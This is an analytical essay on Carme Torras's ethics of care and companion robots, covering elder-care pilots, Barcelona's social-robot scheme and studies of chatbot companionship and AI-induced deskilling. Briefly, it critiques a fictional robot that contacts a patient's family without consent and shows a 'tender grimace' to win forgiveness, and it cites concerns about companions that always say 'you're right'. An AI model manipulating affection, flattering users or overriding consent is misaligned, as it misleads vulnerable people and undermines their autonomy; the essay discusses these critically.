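Torras weighs several positions on emotional bonding with robots. David Levy, who wrote a book on love and sex with robots, thinks many people will fall in love with them and considers this completely normal. Bryson, the sceptic of the robot-nanny debate, thinks artificial companions should be servants that their owners can switch off at will. The philosopher John Sullins takes a position between the two, proposing limits on how robots simulate emotion. Jordi Vallverdú and David Casacuberta are more welcoming. They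 consider empathy the key emotion in healthcare, want machines to detect and mimic it, and think person and machine create the resulting bond together through trust. Sherry Turkle warns that although the robot's emotion is simulated, the feelings it evokes are real and may be strong. She is more interested in "what loving will come to mean" than in whether children will love robot pets more than living ones.

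Levy is mostly predicting what people will feel, while Bryson is prescribing what manufacturers should build. Both could be right, since people might fall in love with machines that nobody should have made lovable. Turkle and the two Spanish philosophers do disagree, about whether a bond can be good for somebody when only one party feels anything.

Torras says that whether robots may feign affection depends on the context. Human carers sometimes do so to make a patient feel better, and she suggests that robots might be allowed to do the same in similar circumstances. But a nurse who is too tired to feel affectionate may still care what happens to the patient, will notice if the pretence upsets him, and can be held responsible for it. A robot only pretends, so someone else has to watch how the pretence affects the patient. Torras partly addresses this by asking for special protection for people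 who are psychologically vulnerable, immature or unfamiliar with technology.

Torras adds that some bonding is inevitable whatever the robot looks like, so designers cannot prevent it by making the robot unattractive. She now also reserves for people the roles that depend on affection and on passing on human values, so robots may take over a carer's routine tasks but never the whole job. In the academy address, she compares robots to versatile household appliances and says they must never act as "emotional substitutes", much as she had objected to "emotional surrogates" in the nursery fourteen years earlier.

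Routine tasks and affection often come together, which complicates Torras's division between them. Feeding someone is routine work, but it also gives them twenty minutes of another person's company and attention. The division holds only if the carer spends the time she saves with the patient. In the essay about 2033, the carer sits at the table, talking and listening, while the robot arms feed the residents.

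### When relatives stop coming

In her essays on elder care, Torras again worries that robots could isolate their users, who might find people too much trouble and whose relatives might leave their care to robots.

Patients at Pere Virgili said they would rather see their families at another time, when everyone could relax, than have them rush in at lunchtime to help with feeding. Torras takes this as some reason to hope that in 2033 relatives will visit because they want to, rather than because someone has to do the feeding.

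The hope is attractive and may well come true for close families, but what patients want does not tell us what relatives will do. Lunch gives a busy son a fixed hour and a reason to come that he cannot easily put off, whereas he can always postpone a pleasant visit. The pilot could not settle this, because it replaced an afternoon snack for five days and did not measure how often families came. A hospital could easily find out by recording visits before the robots arrive and for some months afterwards. If visits fell, it could ask relatives to agree on another regular time before a robot takes over lunch.

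Torras's other answer is to have robots bring people together. A robot could notice that a patient is in low spirits and put them in touch with relatives who are free, or introduce them to people with similar hobbies. In a scenario set in 2033, a robot called Robbie visits Martina, an 82-year-old widow who has woken up dizzy. It takes her vital signs, passes on a neighbour's offer of help and urges her to ring her children and grandchildren, one of whom might come to lunch. It also refuses to tell the neighbour who is ill. But in more serious cases, Robbie or the health centre would contact the family without giving the patient a choice. Unless the patient has agreed to this in advance, it is hard to reconcile with Torras's insistence on consent. The plan also relies on robots reading moods, although Torras warns in her review that machines can do this badly.

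### Why the robots have faces

Torras warns that robots should not imitate intentional states, and that a machine nobody should mistake for a friend can easily look like one, yet her group gave both of its robots faces. She told the academy that patients asked for the feeding robot's face, while Barrué and colleagues write that it came from design sessions with hospital staff. The group added eyes to the memory robot because patients looked for a reaction before they put a piece down.

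The two can be reconciled if the robot uses its face to inform the patient about the task and not to profess feelings for him. Eyes that show disapproval when he lifts the wrong piece give him a hint in a form he already understands. In support of this, Torras's review cites a study in which people cared much more that a robot assistant communicate like a human than that it look or behave like one. It also cites a proposal that every new layer of complexity in a robot's behaviour come with signals that explain what it is about to do.

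Robbie breaks this rule. When Martina asks for one thing too many, it cuts her off because it has only five minutes, then shows a tender grimace on its cartoon face so that she will forgive it. The grimace gives her no information she needs and suggests that the robot cares what she thinks of it. This goes beyond the politeness of a recorded apology on a railway platform, because it can make a person fond of the machine.

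Patients may not make the distinction either. During the pilot, one man used the button version, whose screen showed eyes that never moved. He was delighted with the eyes and kept making funny faces at them. He may only have been entertaining the people in the room, who laughed. Still, the group should ask patients what they think the eyes mean and whether they believe the robot likes them.

It should also test whether the faces are necessary. The memory robot received its eyes and its tagged pieces together, so it is unclear how much the eyes contributed to the improvement in speed. A coloured light could react just as fast, though patients who are used to searching a therapist's face might ignore it. The case for a face is weaker in the feeding robot, whose moving face made no noticeable difference to the meals. Under Torras's principles, a plainer signal is preferable if it works as well.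 Therapists have good reason to keep the face if it works better, and to explain to patients that it is only a signal.

### Beyond one robot and one user

Torras accepts the criticism that ethics of this kind focuses too narrowly on one robot and one user. In 2021 she, the philosopher Begoña Román and their doctoral student Júlia Pareto published a critical review of the literature on assistive robots, grouping its concerns under wellbeing, care and justice. They found that researchers paid much more attention to the user's care and wellbeing than to justice. According to Torras, this is because most authors are roboticists who also build the machines and design the experiments. Her own review gives five of its eight categories to the individual user, but it also cites studies of effects that this focus misses. A robot that dispensed medicines changed how a hospital's pharmacists, technicians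 and assistants divided their work. Robots that collected laundry drew opposite reactions on a maternity ward and a cancer ward.

Vallès-Peris and colleagues argue that a robot's effect on a patient's autonomy depends on the staff, relatives, routines and equipment around it. They therefore want robots that can adapt to many people, not only the user. Two of the three authors built the robot they were studying, so they have inside knowledge of it but also a stake in finding it useful.

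Rules about touching and consent don't address why the hospital needs a feeding robot. Barrué and colleagues write that the best solution would be more staff at mealtimes, but that limited money and a shortage of nurses prevent this. Even if the shortage is real, how much to spend on carers and how to use the hours a robot saves are political choices. Torras wants regulators to consider how institutions use a product and with what consequences, as well as certifying it. She is also setting up LaboRA, an open laboratory for assistive robotics, with an association of fourteen organisations led by the Catalan government. It is meant to involve health services, companies, social scientists and users' associations in designing robots. That would give patients a say earlier than they had with the memory robot, which engineers and the foundation's staff specified.

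## Generative AI and companion machines, 2024–2026

In February 2024 Torras said that artificial intelligence worried her much more than robotics did. A robot is a physical object and takes time to reach people, while anyone with a phone can get a new application in a second. In *Carme Torras*, an interview for Barcelona's science website and the magazine Núvol (Pou, 2024), she said that AI had "got out of hand" and people were now struggling to get it back on track, but that in robotics "we still have time".

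In her 2017 post, Torras had treated social networks and robots as parts of one worldwide experiment, moving too fast for anyone to easily predict its effects even a few years ahead. By 2024 her emphasis had changed, and she put AI and robots on separate timetables. Her view of children and robots had not changed. She told Pou that the trade in companion robots was "very dangerous", because a robot has no experience of life to pass on and a child who lives with one may have trouble developing empathy. She was less worried about very old people without company growing fond of a robot.

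Torras has said little about companion chatbots in particular. Her clearest statement is in *Ètica de la IA i la robòtica social*, the slides of a 2024 talk for Xarxa Òmnia, a Catalan network of community centres for digital inclusion. She asks how to keep people from mistaking chatbots and robots for living beings, and how to keep the most vulnerable from trusting them completely and letting them decide. This repeats her 2017 delegation argument and adds chatbots. The slides don't show whether she thinks chatbots are better or worse company than robots, or whether she has changed her mind about either.

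The short stories in *Estimades màquines* ("Beloved Machines"; Torras, 2020), written two years before ChatGPT appeared, don't settle the matter. In the opening story, Damià, who lives in a care home, gets a surprise visit from his grandson Marc. Years earlier, the two had measured the climb of the Vallvidrera funicular with a spirit level, a tape measure and Thales's theorem. They got 158 metres, while the company said 163. Marc has now brought a GPS receiver that gives 164 at the press of a button, so their old skill is no longer needed. But he leaves the receiver with his grandfather and asks him to map their favourite walks and write to him about what he finds. The next morning, Damià feels for it in his jacket to be sure he didn't dream the visit, and is happy. He loves the machine because of who gave it to him, a kind of attachment that Torras's warnings don't cover.

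Torras gave generative AI a prominent place in her lecture at the Universitat Jaume I in Castelló, which awarded her an honorary doctorate on 24 November 2026. Notícies Digitals' *Carme Torras i Ramon López de Mántaras adverteixen dels riscos d'una IA* (2026) reports her warning that using it indiscriminately can erode independent thought, the capacity for abstraction and logical argument. She had said something similar in 2014 about young researchers who trusted their graphs too readily, but now she was talking about everyone. She was more positive about care robots, saying that technology "does not replace human affection" but frees time for carers and gives patients back their dignity and autonomy.

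Bankinter Innovation Foundation's *Carme Torras*, an account of her talk at a forum in Spain, is undated, but it describes reactions to the feeding arm, so it must come after the group began work at the hospital. In the talk, she warns that robots can create excessive dependence and reduce human contact if institutions introduce them badly. The lecture's sentence about affection sounds like a prediction, and it depends on this same condition.

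### Slow robots and fast software

Torras developed the remark about time in her 2024 review. She argued that regulators started work on AI only after it was in wide use, which is why their many codes are hard to reconcile. Social robots, by their nature, have to spread much more slowly, so engineers, philosophers and social scientists have a chance to think the ethics through together.

The same article gives reasons to doubt this. Torras writes that technological acceleration and social institutions' keenness to adopt automated help "will make everything evolve fast". She quotes the philosopher Norbert Bilbeny, who observes that a robot can pass on exactly what it knows to another robot, which no human can do with everything he has learned. A manufacturer may need years to build and deliver ten thousand robots, but it could change how they all talk overnight. According to the Bankinter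 account, advances in language models should make conversation with robots more fluent. Those advances come from the branch of AI that Torras thinks has got out of hand.

Chatbots weaken the claim further, although Torras does not draw this conclusion herself. Her definition of a social robot requires a body, which excludes characters on a screen. Yet much of what she fears from a companion robot requires only conversation. A lonely person can believe that a chatbot on their phone cares about them, trust it too much and let it make decisions for them. The slow arrival of robots gives regulators time to settle how a machine may lift, wash or feed someone, but not how it may befriend someone, because people may confide in software for years before they own a talking robot.

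### Six hundred robots in Barcelona

Barcelona, Torras's own city, has put social robots into several hundred homes in a scheme that she does not run. Barcelona City Council's *Pilot project extended for the social robot assistant for the elderly* (2021) presented the second version of a robot called ARI and counted about 90,000 residents over 65 who lived alone. The council agreed to buy 600 of the robots more than three years later, as Catalan News' *Barcelona to purchase 600 social robots to boost home care services* (2025) reported in March 2025. The European Union is paying for them. Barcelona City Council's *Pilot project with 600 social robots to improve care at home* (2025) assigns 400 to private homes and 200 to residences for the elderly, on a base budget of 3,799,023 euros, or some 6,300 euros per robot. If all 400 went to people over 65 living alone, there would be one for every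 225 of them. The robots have spread more slowly than any popular chatbot, which so far supports Torras's view.

The robots in Barcelona are for people in the early stages of cognitive decline and dependency, who are similar to the patient in Torras's delegation example. They remind their users about medicines and appointments and answer occasional questions. Aaj News' *Dancing robots bring support, company to Barcelona elderly* (2026) describes one user, Irene Veglison, who is 67 and lives with two cats. Her robot, which she calls Sandi, wakes her in the morning and wishes her goodnight. She had not danced for more than twenty years, but now she sways to a French song while the robot's screen tilts along with her. She can also use the robot to call a social worker, who can switch on its camera to see what is wrong.

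Veglison told the reporters that the robot was no trinket, because many people behind it were "checking whether you've fallen". But in the same report a city councillor described fall alerts as a future feature. Unless Veglison knew of an arrangement the report doesn't mention, she was relying on help that her robot did not yet give, which is the danger Torras's teaching guide describes in machines that seem to care. News coverage may have added to the confusion. Five days later, El Debate's *Barcelona despliega robots asistentes para mayores que viven solas* (2026) listed fall warnings among the robot's functions and named the manufacturer as PAL Robotics of Barcelona instead of the American firm Misty Robotics. In December, Romance (2026), in *Una solución a la soledad*, again said that the robots detected possible falls. The city may have added the function in the meantime, and if so,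 somebody should tell the users exactly what it can detect.

The robot's standby faces include one labelled "loving". Torras accepts a face that helps with a task, but this one appears when there is no task. It matters less than a medicine reminder that works, and Veglison may simply find it funny. Still, its only apparent message to a person with early cognitive decline is that the machine is fond of her.

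The council promises that ARI will not replace any service a user already receives, but this does not protect future visits. El Debate notes that the robots allow closer supervision without more professionals in each home, so a city could keep the promise and still use robots to meet all the growth in demand. Aaj News cites estimates that Spain must double its long-term care workforce by 2030, in a sector that pays about 10,000 euros below the national average. Cheaper supervision makes it easier to put off raising those wages.

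A smaller trial drew similar objections in June 2026, when the region of Castilla-La Mancha announced that it would put two robots into a care home in Albacete. The headline of Cruz (2026), *Los robots irrumpen en las residencias*, contrasts the robots with a system that is asking for more carers, and quotes the verdict "it's absurd". José Manuel Ramírez, one of those interviewed, replied that nobody was considering replacing carers "at this moment", which does not rule out replacing them later. Another interviewee said that no machine could replace the therapeutic value of a conversation or the warmth of a human hand. Torras would agree, and in her Òmnia slides she gives robots only routine tasks "without any added human value", but the carers' dispute is with whoever decides which tasks fit that description.

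El Debate says that the city will use data from the pilot to evaluate the robots and decide whether to extend the scheme. A useful evaluation would compare users with similar people still waiting for a robot, and would count visits and telephone calls from relatives as well as asking users whether they like the robot. Until such results appear, Veglison's pleasure is good evidence that the robot can please someone, but it doesn't show how the 600 robots affect their users' loneliness.

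### Company from a chatbot

Researchers have tested chatbots as companions much more thoroughly than robots. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found in experiments that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. They also followed users for a week and found that they were less lonely after sessions. This benefit supports Torras's tolerance of machine companionship for old people who have no other company, but a week is too short to show whether users stop calling their friends.

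Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 adults for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to a text chatbot or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. At first, the voice versions seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage faded among heavy users. People who used the chatbot most were also lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and spent less time with others. This pattern is consistent with Torras's warning but doesn't prove it, because the researchers randomised the kind of chatbot and let participants decide how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

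Gallup ran a much larger survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which 404 Media reported in November 2026. A third had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but this survey also can't show whether the loneliness was a cause of the friendship or an effect. About 93 per cent of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so companion AI has not left most young people without friends. Neither the survey nor the two trials studied the small children Torras worries about most.

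The Spanish government, in a foresight summary, similarly weighs possible relief from loneliness and anxiety against some dependence among intensive users. It mentions Serenia, a program that offers older people conversation and mental exercises. The most important question for Torras's argument is what the chatbot replaces. A widow loses little if she talks to it instead of watching television, but more if it takes the place of her sister's regular phone call.

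*The phenomenon of attachment to 'social' robots* (2024), by the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research centre, uses a wider definition than Torras's, covering both chatbots and physical robots. The committee says that robots which move around shared spaces invite fewer private, intimate conversations than virtual ones do. If that is right, Torras's definition leaves out the machines most likely to produce the bonds she fears. Physical robots can still inspire attachment, even without affectionate speech. The committee recalls that soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan risked their lives to save mine-clearing robots that never spoke tenderly to them.

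Torras and the committee agree about much of the danger. The committee worries about companions that are always available and always reply "you're right", much like the obliging robots of *La mutació sentimental*. It accepts that attachment may ease loneliness or help patients to take their medicine, and admits that the subject is too new for firm conclusions. It is more pessimistic than Torras about how much it helps to be honest with users about what the machine is. Torras told Pou that the feeding arm begins by warning patients that it cannot understand them and that they should not think of it as a living being. The committee supports such warnings, but says that people who know they are talking to a machine still tend to bond with it.

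They differ most over who should act. Torras speaks mainly to the public and to schools, while the CNRS Ethics Committee addresses researchers, including those in public laboratories like hers. The committee points out that researchers' work on expressive faces, hesitant speech and "engagement" helps companies make machines that people grow attached to, and it asks researchers to reconsider whether a robot needs a human form or simulated emotion at all. It also wants large, long-term, independent studies and a permanent observatory. This is the more useful programme, because someone has to find out how large the risks of attachment are, and for whom, before schools can teach children about them.

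### Losing the habit of thinking

The Castelló lecture's warning about skill loss is better supported, at least for learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with their books and notes, some with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, and some with a tutoring version that gave hints and withheld the answer. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised marks by 48 per cent and the tutor by 127 per cent. In a later exam taken without either tool, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without a chatbot, while pupils who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practised without one.

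Because the researchers assigned the tools at random, the result is evidence of causation. However, the study covers only one school and a handful of sessions, and it shows pupils failing to acquire a skill rather than losing one they already had. The tutor's result also fits the approach Torras's group took with its memory-training robot. A well-designed tutor can even improve learning. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that 194 Harvard physics students learned more, in less time, from such an AI tutor than from a good class.

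The evidence that ChatGPT harms people's writing ability is weaker than its fame suggests. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and most of them could not quote correctly from an essay they had just written. These results suggest that they were less engaged in the writing, but do not show that they had become worse at it. Only 18 people returned for the session in which the researchers swapped the tools.

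Medicine offers an example closer to the loss of an established skill. Torras told Pou about an experiment in which radiologists and a machine each misread 5 per cent of X-rays, while radiologists who checked the machine's diagnoses misread 1 per cent. She called this the way forward, but added that doctors may accept the machine's diagnosis without looking. A hospital can quickly correct that lapse of attention, but doctors who do look may gradually become worse at spotting problems. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some before the centres introduced it and some after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The doctors were experienced,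 but the study was not randomised, and the patients or the workload may have changed over the same months.

None of these studies measured abstraction or logical argument, the abilities that Torras named in Castelló, and all used systems much weaker than those of late 2026. Better systems could make the problem worse, since people have less reason to check a machine that is nearly always right. They also make some skills less worth keeping, as Torras seemed to accept about remembering telephone numbers. The case for keeping a skill is strongest when people need it to notice the machine's mistakes or to learn harder skills.

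### Rules and lessons

Torras said in Castelló that regulation is very necessary, especially in care. In the forum talk she wanted specific limits on how robots collect, store and use personal data, because a machine that follows people around the house can gather information without their noticing. Her Òmnia slides on the European Union's AI Act say that it deals with manipulation that overrides free will and the exploitation of people's age or disability, among other matters. Such rules can address a company that designs a chatbot to keep lonely people talking, but they do much less about a chatbot that deceives nobody and is easier company than a tired husband.

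Torras relies on education for this, as she did in 2020. She told Pou that the first thing to do about AI was to educate the population, and in Castelló she asked for teaching about its benefits and risks from primary school to university, above all for engineers and computer scientists. Her model is a free online course from the University of Helsinki and the company MinnaLearn, now available in Catalan. She said almost everybody in Finland had taken it, which is an exaggeration; the organisers had set out to reach one per cent of Finns. The course shows that there is no magic behind the machine, which should help people judge when to trust it. It will probably do less to reduce attachment, if the CNRS committee is right that people bond with machines even when they know they are machines.

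Torras also wants better stories. In 2024 she told Pou that science-fiction writers had a responsibility to imagine more utopias, since people who hear only dystopias may end up bringing them about. An abstract, apparently hers, in the programme for UAB's April 2026 conference, *Estimades màquines* (2026), recommends using fiction to try out different courses of action before choosing a future. In Castelló she asked for "rigorous utopias" built on curiosity, teamwork and responsibility. The request is odd coming from the author of *La mutació sentimental*, a dystopia that has worked well in her teaching for years, but people designing companion machines need some picture of a good one as well as warnings about what to avoid.
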